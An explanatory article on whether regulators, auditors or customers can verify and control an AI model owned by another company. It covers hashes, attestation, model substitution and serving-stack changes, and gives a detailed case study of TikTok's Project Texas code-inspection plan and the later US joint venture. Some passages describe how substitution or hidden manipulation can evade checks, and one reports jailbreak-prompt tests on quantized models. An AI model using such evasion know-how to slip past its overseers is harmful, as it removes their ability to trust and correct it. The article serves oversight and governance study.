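# Can a third party verifiably control an AI model it does not own?

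## What it means to control and check a model someone else owns

Third-party verification of an AI model gives someone outside the company that developed it evidence about which model is answering users' requests. Third-party control gives that outsider some power over the service, such as the ability to refuse a change or switch it off. Governments want both for models they buy or regulate. Auditors and business customers have a similar interest, because an auditor's certificate or a customer's tests are of little use if the company later serves a different model. All of them start from a weak position, since someone who uses a model over a network sees only a name and the text that comes back.

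Inspectors of ordinary software can tie a finding to a specific version. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that a notice of a security flaw lists the affected versions, and that an audit of a device's built-in software cites a fingerprint of the exact file. Anyone can later check whether the finding applies to their copy. The name of a hosted model, however, only directs a request to a service, whose parts the company assembles at that moment and changes on its own schedule. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. The public name stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had tested the model the week before had no way to tell whether the results still held.

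The most important of those parts are the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A large model has billions of them, and together with the model's code they determine how it responds. The serving stack surrounds the weights and includes the code that runs the calculation, the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's words), the filters that block some requests or answers, the routing that decides where each request goes, and various settings. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking what coding services claim about their models, also lists the reasoning mode and the numerical format among the things a provider can change without the customer seeing it.

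### Owner, operator, host and verifier

The owner is the company that develops a model and holds the rights to it. The operator runs the service that answers users. The host supplies and physically controls the machines. The verifier is the outside party that checks what is running: a regulator, an auditor, a customer or someone they appoint. One company can hold several roles, as Oracle did when it hosted and inspected TikTok's code.

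*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, divides the roles similarly, with the user in place of the verifier. In the paper, a cloud company that rents out bare machines is only a host, but one that also sells the model's answers, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service, is both host and operator. The paper assumes that none of the parties wants to trust the others. The owner wants to keep the weights secret from the host, and users want to keep their prompts secret from both. Adding a verifier makes this harder, because the verifier wants proof about the weights, which the owner will not show.

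When a company serves its own model, it is both owner and operator, and the host is either the company itself or a data centre it rents from. Without special access, an outside verifier can see the model's outputs, any labels the service attaches to them, and the public documentation, so nearly everything it learns comes through the company it is checking.

Running a company's model on another party's machines changes what each party can do. The US Department of Defense uses Anthropic's Claude inside classified networks, and in 2026 the two fought in court over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a company that might shut off its model at any time because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic told a federal appeals court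 in April that after deployment it could not see into the model or technically control it and had no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test models beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Ramasamy of Anthropic had earlier written that the company could deliver updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), a repost of a WIRED report.

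According to this account, the customer can veto a change and the owner cannot see what its model is doing, but the account comes from a party to a lawsuit. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that in August 2026 a judge in Northern California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation". Such a ruling is not a technical inspection of who can access the machines.

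### Identity, coverage, behaviour and authority

Arguments about controlling someone else's model often run four questions together, and a good answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

Identity is the question of whether the running model is the one that somebody inspected. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) frames this from the user's side, as whether the person who receives a prediction can know that it came from the original audited model. Ristea and Mavroudis make the question precise by splitting every safety claim into two parts: that someone evaluated a particular configuration and found that it had some property, and that the system people now reach under that name is that configuration. An audit can be right about the first part and still be useless to a later user who cannot check the second.

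Their notation helps separate identity from coverage. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that a name i reaches in circumstances c, which include the time, user, region and account type. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. Suppose an auditor examined configuration s. Checking identity means establishing that r(i; c) = s in a particular case, such as on the machine the auditor is looking at today. Coverage requires the equation to hold for every c in C, so that every request goes to the inspected model. A company could truthfully show an auditor the right model on one machine while sending most of its traffic to a different model.

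A check can miss some versions of a model in use even when the company deceives no one. Companies release updates to some users before others, compare two versions on live traffic and adapt services to local law. To test whether a model name identifies a single configuration, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from OpenAI's service between March and May 2026, using six model names with the same prompt, settings and account. Each response carried a label that OpenAI described as identifying the configuration behind it. The most stable name, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o that OpenAI documents as fixed, returned 37 different labels, and the general name gpt-4.1 returned 223. No single label accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses. OpenAI does not publicly document what the label covers, so a new label may reflect only different hardware or serving software running the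 same weights. The results are good evidence that a model name does not identify a single configuration, but they are not evidence that OpenAI swapped one model for another.

Checking a model someone else owns also raises the question of what counts as the same model. *CertClaim* reports that existing tests either flag honest providers for permitted changes or miss models derived from the one claimed. It proposes listing the permitted configurations in the claim, then testing whether any single one explains all the evidence. A verifier who hasn't agreed on such a list with the operator will struggle to interpret a failed check.

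Whether the inspected model behaves acceptably is a separate question, which only testing and judgement can answer. The answer applies to the whole configuration, because the same weights may act differently under another system prompt or without a filter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists claims about a deployment that an outsider might want to verify, including that the model has passed an evaluation against some norm or regulation, that particular safeguards were in place, and that automated oversight was running. The last two concern the serving stack more than the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of ensuring that filters stay attached to a model in safety-critical uses, and adds that models may change more often than anyone audits them.

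Authority is the outsider's power to refuse an update or stop the service. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, argues that a verifier must be able to grant or withhold privileges, because recording the results of its checks where nobody looks does not improve security. Conversely, a government can have the power to stop a model without any technical means of checking it. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 US officials used a legal order to require Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company itself then suspended them.

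### The technical vocabulary

Most technical proposals for answering these questions use a few tools, nearly all of which rely on the hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any ordinary size. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies fingerprints of 160 to 512 bits. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

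A digital signature links the fingerprint to a person or company. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a signature reveals unauthorised changes to data and authenticates the signer, and the recipient can use it to prove to others who signed. A signature is not evidence of the signed file's quality.

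A commitment is a published value, often a hash, that binds a company to particular weights without revealing them. If the company later changes the weights, they no longer match the value. This helps only if someone can check whether the weights in use match the commitment.

People read a program's source code, but the machine runs a binary that a compiler produces from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that auditing the source is therefore not enough, because whoever compiles the program could add something the auditors never saw. Reproducible builds address this problem. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. If other parties repeat the build and get the same file, they can rule out such an addition. The method covers the serving code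 but not the weights, which come out of training, so a verifier has to fingerprint those separately.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's administrator, and even the operating system cannot read its memory. An owner can therefore run secret weights on a host's machines while trusting the host much less. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about which software it loaded, and a distant party checks the signature and compares the statement with what it expected. The Trusted Computing Group cautions that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. A customer who learns the hash of the program running on a machine has learned little unless someone has examined that program.

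Escrow is a legal arrangement more than a technical one. The owner deposits code, weights or keys with a neutral party, which releases them only on agreed conditions, such as the owner going out of business. Escrow can protect a customer's access to a model, but the deposited copy doesn't show which model the operator is currently serving.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything about its secret inputs. In principle, a company could use one to show that an answer came from the weights it had committed to while keeping those weights private. Many of these tools aim to expose model substitution, in which a company replaces or alters the model that it promised or that an auditor examined.

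### One model and three files

If a model has 70 billion parameters (also called weights) and each takes up two bytes, its file is 140 GB. SHA-256, one of the procedures in NIST's standard, reduces that file to a 32-byte fingerprint. An auditor who has examined the model can include the fingerprint in a report, and anyone with an exact copy of the file will compute the same one.

Flipping the last bit of one weight typically changes that weight by less than one per cent and leaves the other 69,999,999,999 unchanged. Users would be unlikely to notice, but the new fingerprint would bear no resemblance to the old one.

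The third file is a compressed copy. Quantization, a common way to make models cheaper to run, rounds each weight to a coarser scale. Using four bits per weight allows only sixteen possible values and shrinks the file to 35 GB, or about 39 GB in a typical format that also stores scaling information. This file's hash also differs from the original's, but comparing the hashes doesn't show that far more has changed than in the file with the single flipped bit.

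Experiments disagree on whether the compressed copy behaves differently. *Attestable Audits* (2025) compared compressed copies with one another and found similar accuracy on a set of exam questions, with a 4-bit copy answering 56.2% correctly and an 8-bit copy 57.5%. Refusals are less predictable. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three small chat models against their 4-bit copies. On 400 prompts designed to talk a model out of its safety training, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time and the copy 34.8%, so compression made it refuse more. Qwen2.5-3B shifted the other way on a test that supplied the opening of a compliant reply to a harmful request. The original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the copy 24.2%. The third model showed no significant shift, and a different 4-bit format caused little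 change in either Llama or Qwen2.5.

Kaya concludes that each copy needs its own comparison with the original. The models in that study are about a twentieth of the size of the one imagined here, so the figures may not apply to it. Whatever the figures, a hash mismatch shows only that the file is different, not whether the model's behaviour has changed or whether any change is for better or worse.

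A matching hash proves that the machine loaded the expected weights, provided that someone trustworthy computed the hash from the weights the machine actually loaded. The hash covers only the weights, so a new system prompt or a missing filter would not change it. A match also does not show that the model is safe, since a dangerous model's weights can match their expected hash too.

### The kinds of published evidence

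Case records, chiefly those of TikTok and of Huawei and other foreign equipment suppliers, show what happened when governments relied on a trusted host or on reading source code, and who had the power to refuse. Most of that software was not an AI model, so the lessons about authority apply to AI better than the technical ones. Deployed systems, in which one company holds another's weights or hardware attests to what it has loaded, show what firms can run at commercial scale and which parties a customer still has to trust. Experiments measure how reliably a method links an audit to the model being served, or detects a substituted one, under conditions the researchers chose. Theory, especially work on cryptographic proofs, establishes what a verifier could be sure of under certain assumptions and how much extra computation that requires. Audit practice and law show what an outsider may demand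 from an AI company today and what happens if the company refuses.

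## Project Texas: a trusted host for code it did not write

TikTok is a short-video app with about 170 million monthly users in the United States. Its ultimate parent, ByteDance, is based in China and originally developed the recommendation engine, which decides which video each person sees next. US officials worried that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to gather data on Americans or influence what they watch. In August 2022, TikTok proposed that ByteDance keep writing the code while Oracle, an American cloud company, inspected it and ran it on its own machines. TikTok publicly called the effort Project Texas, but the government never signed the agreement.

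Under Project Texas, ByteDance was the owner, a new US subsidiary would be the operator, and Oracle would be both the host and the main verifier. The case is closer to the problem of controlling an AI model than most disputes over foreign software are, because TikTok's recommendation engine is a machine-learning system. According to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the engine selects a pool of candidate videos, which trained models then score and rank for each viewer.

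The proposal came out of a long negotiation. ByteDance bought Musical.ly, an app aimed at Americans, in 2017 and relaunched TikTok in the United States the following year. In 2020, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, concluded that TikTok could not reduce the risk enough. President Trump then ordered ByteDance to sell. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case at both sides' request so they could look for an alternative. TikTok sent what it presented as its final draft on 23 August 2022.

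### The draft agreement

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I of II* (2024), a collection of papers from the later lawsuit, includes a partly redacted draft of the National Security Agreement. The agreement would have put a separate company, TikTok U.S. Data Security Inc., between ByteDance and the American service, as a wholly owned subsidiary of TikTok's existing US company. Its three directors had to be US citizens with no other citizenship, have no past or present ties to ByteDance, and be eligible for a security clearance. The government could object to any of them. ByteDance had to fund the subsidiary but could not direct its work. The subsidiary would run the service, while the existing US company would keep control of business strategy and the development of new features.

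Oracle's title was "Trusted Technology Provider". The US platform (the servers and software behind the app) would run only in Oracle's cloud, except for some of the networks that deliver video from machines near the viewer. Oracle would also monitor traffic between the platform and ByteDance's other systems and block anything unexpected. TikTok and ByteDance would pay Oracle, but they could not dismiss it without the government's written consent, and the government could order them to replace it. Oracle's duties came from a separate contract, which TikTok and ByteDance promised to enforce.

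Inspectors would read the code at Dedicated Transparency Centers, secure sites in the United States. Supporting sites were allowed in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. At least one center had to be on Oracle's premises. ByteDance had to supply all its current and future code for the US service at the centers, and the source code could not leave them. ByteDance kept title to the code and could monitor the centers to protect its trade secrets, as long as this did not compromise Oracle's confidential inspection.

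With each version, ByteDance would supply a software bill of materials, a list of every component and its origin. Oracle could use the list to check third-party code for known flaws. Oracle would also have to confirm that the list matched the code, using digital signatures "to the extent possible". For outside programs that came without source code, Oracle could decide how much checking was necessary and feasible.

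Oracle's engineers would then look for security flaws and malicious code, using whatever mix of automated tools and human reading they chose. The first full inspection was due within 180 days of the subsidiary's start date, unless the government extended the deadline. ByteDance could keep updating the code in the meantime, but Oracle could forbid any update that would delay the inspection. If Oracle and the subsidiary disagreed about whether code was secure, the subsidiary's security committee would decide, and Oracle could appeal to the government. A separate Source Code Inspector would also check the code for vulnerabilities and report directly to officials. The subsidiary and Oracle would choose this inspector, though the government could object, and the companies would put money for the work in escrow each year.

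Only Oracle and the subsidiary could compile ByteDance's code for the American service, and they had to do it inside Oracle's cloud. British inspectors of Huawei's equipment spent years trying to match the supplier's binaries to its source. A verifier can skip that comparison if all deployed code is built on its own systems and the build tools are sound.

The draft had separate rules for the recommendation engine, which it defined to include "statistical weights and parameters". The subsidiary had to make sure that all training took place in Oracle's cloud. Oracle would periodically test whether the engine's rules and algorithms matched documentation that the subsidiary supplied. An audit could therefore confirm that the engine worked as described without anyone having judged the description. An adverse finding could not rest solely on the videos that the engine recommended, on the grounds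 that a learning system may produce varied results while working as documented. If ByteDance did not fix a confirmed problem, the remedy in this part of the draft was that the government could publish the finding after giving ByteDance at least two days to comment.

Other provisions offered stronger remedies. Only ByteDance could change its code, but Oracle, the subsidiary, the government or an independent monitor could demand a change. If ByteDance refused or did not act in time, and Oracle saw no other way to secure compliance, Oracle had to give notice and suspend users' access two to four days later. A majority of the subsidiary's security committee could overrule Oracle by certifying to the government that the suspension was unnecessary and explaining why. The government could also order a temporary stop for certain violations, a power that TikTok called a "kill switch".

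### The route of a single update

Suppose a ByteDance engineer rewrites part of the code that ranks videos. ByteDance keeps a mirror of its code at the transparency center, so Oracle can see the change at once, along with a new bill of materials. The subsidiary or Oracle compiles the revised code in Oracle's cloud, using only components stored there. Oracle signs the bill of materials for the compiled program, and nothing may go onto the platform without that signature. The subsidiary then deploys the program.

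Under the draft in the U.S. Supreme Court appendix, Oracle had to finish inspecting code for the phone app before users received it, but could inspect server code up to 30 days after deployment. The engine runs on the servers, so a change to how TikTok chose videos could have been live for up to a month before Oracle inspected it.

David Newman, then the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, described a stricter process in a declaration for the lawsuit (U.S. Supreme Court, *Joint Appendix Volume II of II*, 2024). He wrote that Oracle would review updates before they reached the US platform. The draft applies that rule to the app but not to the servers.

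If Oracle found malicious code on the twentieth day, it would have one business day to report it, and would tell the government before telling ByteDance. Oracle could then demand a correction, and ByteDance would have three days to respond. If ByteDance refused, the suspension procedure would start and take two to four more days, plus any time Oracle spent looking for alternatives.

The engine's weights change whenever it is retrained on new viewing data, even if nobody touches the code. The review of each update applied to code and related files from ByteDance, and excluded anything the subsidiary developed itself. Weights trained in Oracle's cloud would therefore seem to come under the periodic audits of the engine rather than this review. Oracle would at least have custody of the weights, which few verifiers of AI models have. But the draft's article on the code and the engine has no step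 for fingerprinting the weights or comparing one version with the next.

### What TikTok did without a signature

TikTok formed the subsidiary in May 2022, three months before it sent the last draft, and later adopted parts of the plan voluntarily. It told the D.C. Circuit that it had worked with Oracle to move the US platform into Oracle's cloud and that Oracle had full access to the source code. According to TikTok, Oracle and the subsidiary reviewed updates from ByteDance, and the subsidiary deployed the recommendation engine and approved any decision to promote or demote content in the United States. The court reported all this as TikTok's account and did not test it.

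Under the voluntary version, which had no signed agreement, government officials had no contractual right to reject a director, replace Oracle or order a temporary stop to the service, and ByteDance owed them no duty not to interfere with the subsidiary.

By 2024 the arrangement had been running long enough to produce evidence of how well it worked. But neither Newman, in the public version of his declaration, nor TikTok's expert, who responded to him, reported how much of the code Oracle had read or what it had found. That information would have been better evidence of the plan's feasibility than either man's predictions.

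### Two billion lines of code

In March 2023 the government told ByteDance that the draft agreement was inadequate and that only a sale would be enough. Congress passed a law requiring a sale in April 2024, and TikTok challenged it. Newman's declaration explained why the government had refused to sign the agreement. Christopher Simkins, who had once represented the Justice Department on CFIUS and later co-founded a cybersecurity company, responded as TikTok's expert. He assumed for the sake of argument that the threat from China was high, and considered only whether the agreement would contain it. He had not seen the classified parts of the government's evidence.

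Both declarations are in the second volume of the U.S. Supreme Court appendix, and much of their disagreement is about the size of the code. In 2022, ByteDance told the government that TikTok's source code had 2 billion lines. Newman compared this with about 50 million for Windows and 10 million for Zoom. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review the code even if nobody changed it. ByteDance changed it regularly, and Newman concluded that "perfect review would be an impossibility".

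Simkins objected that Newman was comparing different things. Windows and Zoom are programs on a user's device, whereas the 2 billion lines covered TikTok's app and all the servers behind it. TikTok's app for Apple devices had 18.6 million lines in 2022. Google's code had reportedly reached 2 billion lines almost ten years earlier. Simkins said he had reviewed systems at least as large as TikTok's, and that in his experience the difficulty depended less on the number of lines than on how the code was organised and how much of it was open-source.

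He was right about the comparison, but the figure for the app does little to support his case, because the app is less than 1 per cent of the total and the recommendation engine is in the rest.

The draft also allowed far less time for the first inspection than Oracle had said it needed. Dividing the lines by the days gives the pace that each would require:

| Code | Time for review | Lines per day |
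|---|---|---|
| All 2 billion lines | 3 years (Oracle's estimate) | 1.8 million |
| All 2 billion lines | 180 days (the draft's deadline) | 11.1 million |
| App for Apple devices, 18.6 million lines | 180 days | 103,000 |

To meet the deadline, Oracle would have had to work about six times as fast as it had estimated. If 1,000 engineers worked eight hours a day without a day off, each would have to review about 11,000 lines a day, or 23 a minute, which is too fast for anyone to read unfamiliar code carefully.

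Simkins said that reviewers usually combine several methods. They use automated scanners to search the code for problems, compare copied open-source libraries with the public originals and examine any differences, and read only selected parts of the rest themselves. They would use the bill of materials to find their way around the code, and would also run the compiled program in a secure environment to see how it behaved. He considered the task "scalable" and 180 days enough.

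The two figures may well describe different kinds of review. Newman passed on Oracle's estimate without explaining which kind Oracle meant. Scanning all the code and reading only parts of it is much quicker than examining every line, though it provides less assurance. Scanners are good at finding familiar kinds of mistake, but a capable owner who wanted to hide something could make it look like ordinary code. The government was worried about that kind of owner, so it had some reason to want more than the industry's usual practice.

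Simkins also made the timetable sound shorter than it was. He counted the 180 days from when the agreement was signed, but the draft counted them from the subsidiary's start date, which could be 180 days after signing. Even without an extension, the first full inspection might not have finished until a year after signing.

He had a better answer to constant change. Once reviewers have been through the code, they can compare each new version with the one they have already examined and concentrate on the differences. The draft gave Oracle a continuous view of the code and its changes. Simkins took this to mean a full history, which would let reviewers trace an anomaly to the update that introduced it. The amount of continuing work would then depend on how much ByteDance changed each day, and neither man gave that figure. But if the first inspection missed a problem, later comparisons will miss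 it too, because they don't show lines that stay the same.

The draft clearly supports Simkins on one point of fact. Newman wrote of ByteDance engineers in China "developing and deploying" the source code. Under the draft, they would have developed it, but only Oracle and the subsidiary could compile and deploy it.

### Promotion by hand, and outputs that look the same

Newman also argued that reading every line of the code would not be enough. TikTok's employees can promote a chosen video by hand, a practice known as heating, and viewers cannot tell. Heating has an ordinary commercial use, because spreading popular videos keeps people watching and makes advertising more valuable. The same feature could also spread videos that the Chinese government wanted Americans to see. The code would be identical in both cases, so an inspector would learn that the feature existed but not why somebody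 had used it.

According to Simkins, this overlooked who would control heating in the United States. Each promotion campaign had an identification number and would need the subsidiary's approval before its videos reached American users. Oracle and an independent monitor would check the software and data against TikTok's written policies, and the government could ask for an audit at any time. He argued that heating would leave records that auditors could readily check, rather than provide a way around the agreement.

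The reply is reasonable, but it relies on approvals and records instead of the code inspection in the original plan, which is a partial concession to Newman's point. The records would expose a campaign that bypassed the subsidiary, but would be less useful against one the subsidiary had approved for a plausible commercial reason, because that entry would look like all the others. An AI model's operator has similar freedom when writing its system prompt.

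Newman did not think watching the results would help either. He imagined a foreign adversary invading an American ally. Videos critical of America's relationship with that ally might then appear in people's feeds because Americans liked them, because TikTok's staff thought them newsworthy, or because the Chinese government had asked for them. The feeds would look much the same in each case. Kevin Vorndran, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, likewise wrote that it was difficult to tell whether the algorithm's choices came from a legitimate commercial input or a covert malicious one.

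Simkins answered that ByteDance could not manipulate the engine once it was running. The engine would learn from data on what Americans watched. That data would stay in Oracle's cloud, controlled by Oracle and the subsidiary, and ByteDance would lack the technical access to feed in anything else. He said the code review was meant to stop ByteDance or anyone else from secretly interfering with the engine after deployment, and accepted that it was "not necessarily" meant to show how the algorithm made its decisions.

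These controls would make outside interference much harder, but they would do less about a bias in the design. ByteDance would still write the code that determined what the engine learned to favour. Oracle would test that code against the documentation, so a documented preference would pass. The draft's rule about outcomes was consistent with Newman's view that outputs are ambiguous, but it made bias harder to establish, because a suspicious pattern in the recommendations could not justify an adverse finding unless someone also found a fault in the software or its data.

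All of this concerned what might happen. Steven Weber, another of TikTok's experts, noted that Casey Blackburn, a senior intelligence official who gave evidence for the government, had reported having no information that China had coerced ByteDance or TikTok into covertly manipulating what Americans saw on the app. But by Newman's own argument, such manipulation would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance.

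### Trust and the power to stop

Newman compared the draft with security agreements that the government had been willing to sign. If a Chinese company invested in a business beside a military site, for example, officials could require fences, identity checks at the gate, a logbook and cameras, and then see whether the company was keeping its promises. With TikTok, permitted and forbidden activities would look alike from outside, and there was too much code and data for either the government or Oracle to review fully. The government would therefore have to rely on ByteDance, which it did not trust. Chinese law could compel the company to help the authorities and keep quiet about it. Newman also cited Forbes reports that ByteDance employees had improperly tracked journalists through their IP addresses, and noted that the reports appeared after TikTok had set up the subsidiary.

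Simkins thought these incidents proved little about an agreement that nobody had signed or fully put into effect. He wrote that the government had used independent boards in hundreds of earlier agreements, including some where it had negative intelligence about the foreign parent. He mainly objected that Newman had not explained why officials could not rely on Oracle. Oracle and several other American firms would do the monitoring at TikTok's expense and report to the government, which would only have to read their findings and decide what to do. Newman's declaration does give a partial explanation. He thought the job was beyond Oracle's resources too, but he did not suggest that Oracle would be dishonest.

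The two men also disagreed about data transfers. The draft let ByteDance receive some data, including business metrics, certain e-commerce records and information that creators chose to share. Newman argued that monitors would see these transfers but could not tell legitimate ones from harmful ones. Simkins replied that the exceptions were narrow and needed the government's consent, and that Oracle could block any unexpected flow.

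They described the government's kill switch very differently. Newman saw it as a temporary stop for a short list of mostly obvious violations, such as failing to pay Oracle, keeping it from the source code or deploying code that had not gone through review. Officials could not use the switch merely because intelligence agencies were worried about the algorithm. They would have to learn of a threat in time to act, and ByteDance could contest each step.

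Simkins emphasised the government's power to respond to violations, including its sole discretion to decide whether one had occurred. An order to stop the service had to take effect within three days, and if TikTok did not comply, the government could direct Oracle to cut off access. Simkins knew of no other CFIUS agreement with so strong a unilateral remedy. He also pointed to Oracle's separate power to suspend the service over problems in the code, but did not mention that the subsidiary's security committee could overrule Oracle.

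The two accounts are compatible, because the government would have had wide discretion over whether a listed violation had happened but could not have added to the list. An official who suspected that the engine favoured Chinese propaganda but could not point to a listed violation would have had no right to use the switch. When the government did have grounds, its threat to use the switch would have been credible because Oracle, as host, could disconnect the service without ByteDance's help.

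### The court rulings

On 6 December 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law. The majority assumed that strict scrutiny applied. This is the most demanding test for a restriction on speech, and it requires the government to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its purpose. TikTok argued that the draft agreement was such a measure. According to the court's summary, the executive rejected the agreement because some data would still flow to China and ByteDance could still exert control over the American operation. Officials also did not trust the companies to comply, and lacked the visibility and resources to check.

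The judges did not second-guess that assessment, because they thought courts should defer to the political branches on whether the safeguards adequately protected national security. They did not find that reviewing TikTok's code was technically impossible, or choose between Oracle's three years and the draft's 180 days. They did not need to, because they worked from written declarations and concluded that no dispute over "essential facts" prevented a decision. Chief Judge Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied a less demanding test.

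The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect, in an unsigned opinion with no dissents. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny, which gives the government more latitude in choosing measures. The justices relied on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China. Their decision did not depend on the argument about manipulated recommendations, so they did not need to decide whether Oracle could have detected such manipulation. The law required a change of ownership, which eventually came with the joint venture of 2026.

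## What happened after TikTok's US business changed hands

TikTok had not been sold when the 2024 law took effect on 19 January 2025, and it briefly went offline in the United States. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law while negotiations continued, and in September 2025 he approved the outline of a deal. In December, TikTok and ByteDance signed binding agreements with Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, as Ortutay reported in *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025). TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC took over the American service on 22 January 2026. The new company grew out of U.S. Data Security (USDS), the subsidiary that TikTok had created for Project Texas.

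Fortune (2026) observed that the deal largely followed Project Texas, with ownership the key difference. The case is therefore a fairly direct test of what a new owner adds when the host stays the same and much of the code still comes from the previous owner.

### Owners, directors and reviewers

Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, a copy of the venture's founding statement, lists the shareholders. Silver Lake, Oracle and the Emirati firm MGX are the "managing investors" and hold 15% each. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, the largest single stake. The other 35.1% belongs to a group that includes Michael Dell's family office and affiliates of the trading firm Susquehanna and the investment firm General Atlantic.

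The venture is responsible for Americans' data, the security of the US apps, the recommendation algorithm and content moderation. TikTok's global business still runs US advertising, marketing and e-commerce through its own American companies. It also manages "global product interoperability", which lets American and foreign users see each other's videos.

In its founding statement, the venture promises to review and validate source code continuously, "assisted by" Oracle. The 2022 draft agreement had put Oracle in charge of that inspection. Oracle now owns part of the company whose code it helps to check, so it would lose money if it found a reason to suspend the service. One of its executives also sits on the company's board. Oracle would have had a financial interest under the draft too, because TikTok and ByteDance would have paid it, but a fee would have given it a smaller stake in the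 company's success than a share of the profits does.

| | 2022 draft agreement | Venture's founding statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of the US operator | ByteDance, through TikTok's US company | Investor group; ByteDance holds 19.9% |
| Directors | Three, with no past or present ties to ByteDance | Seven, including TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew |
| Code review | Oracle, plus a separate inspector reporting to the government | The venture, with Oracle's help |
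| Compiling the code | Only Oracle or the subsidiary, in Oracle's cloud | Not mentioned |
| Training the algorithm | In Oracle's cloud | By the venture, on US user data; algorithm secured in Oracle's cloud |
| Government power to stop the service | Yes, for listed violations | Not mentioned |

A press release is much shorter than a contract, so the venture may have made commitments on the last points that it did not announce. On the published terms, the new arrangement is stronger than the draft on ownership but weaker on the independence of the people doing the checking. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, and its chief security officer, Will Farrell, both previously worked for TikTok. The service would be hard to run without people who know it, but the draft called for directors who had never worked for TikTok.

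### The licence and the retraining

The founding statement does not identify the algorithm's owner. Trivium China, a research firm, called the ownership "not fully clear" in *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). White House officials had said in September 2025 that Oracle would license a copy of the algorithm, according to Fortune's *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025). Senator Edward Markey (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, described the final arrangement as a licence from ByteDance to the venture, and asked the venture for a copy of the licence in May 2026.

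ByteDance's influence depends on the terms of the licence. If ByteDance handed over one copy of the code and the venture's engineers have maintained it since, its influence is limited to whatever that copy contained. If ByteDance keeps supplying new versions, reviewers have to catch any problem in each one. Markey asked President Trump in 2025 whether the licence was a single transfer or needed regular renewal, whether ByteDance's later changes would reach the American version, and whether ByteDance would provide technical support.

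The venture said in its statement that it will "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US user data. Engineers who build such an algorithm write code that determines which signals it uses, such as how long somebody watched a video, and what counts as success. Training then adjusts the algorithm's weights until it predicts viewers' behaviour well by that standard. Retraining adjusts the weights again using new data, but doesn't change what counts as success.

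Suppose ByteDance's code gave sharing a video twice the weight of watching it to the end. Retrained on American data, the engine would learn which videos Americans share, but the two-to-one ratio would remain until someone edited the code. The venture has promised to "update" the algorithm, which may include such edits, but its statement gives no examples.

Retraining from scratch can remove a bias that the old weights picked up from old data. If the engineers instead continue from ByteDance's weights, as developers often do to save time and computing power, some of what the engine learned earlier may remain. The founding statement doesn't specify which method the venture uses. It also refers to "the" algorithm, although TikTok uses several models to choose and rank videos. Markey asked the venture which of these models it would retrain and whether they included the core recommendation system.

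Retraining also complicates verification. Each round produces new weights with a new hash, so an inspector who approved one version cannot use its hash to check a later one. The inspector would need a record connecting every version to the code and data that produced it.

The government rejected the 2022 draft even though it required all training to take place in Oracle's cloud, so retraining was not a new safeguard either.

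In his letter to the venture, Markey repeated the Justice Department's earlier doubts about reviewing so much code and added that ByteDance could hide a malicious change in an urgent security fix. The venture would then have to choose between releasing the fix at once, with little review, and leaving users exposed while its engineers read the code. This scenario is hypothetical, and it could arise only if ByteDance still supplies updates, which depends on the licence.

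### The statute's two conditions

The 2024 law lets TikTok continue under new owners if the President determines that a sale is a "qualified divestiture". To qualify, the sale must end any foreign adversary's control of the app and preclude any "operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls. Under the law, such a relationship includes "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any agreement to share data.

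ByteDance's 19.9% stake matters for the first condition because the law treats a company as foreign-controlled if people or firms from an adversary country own 20% or more of it. The stake doesn't affect the second condition, which ByteDance could breach by helping to run the algorithm even if it sold every share.

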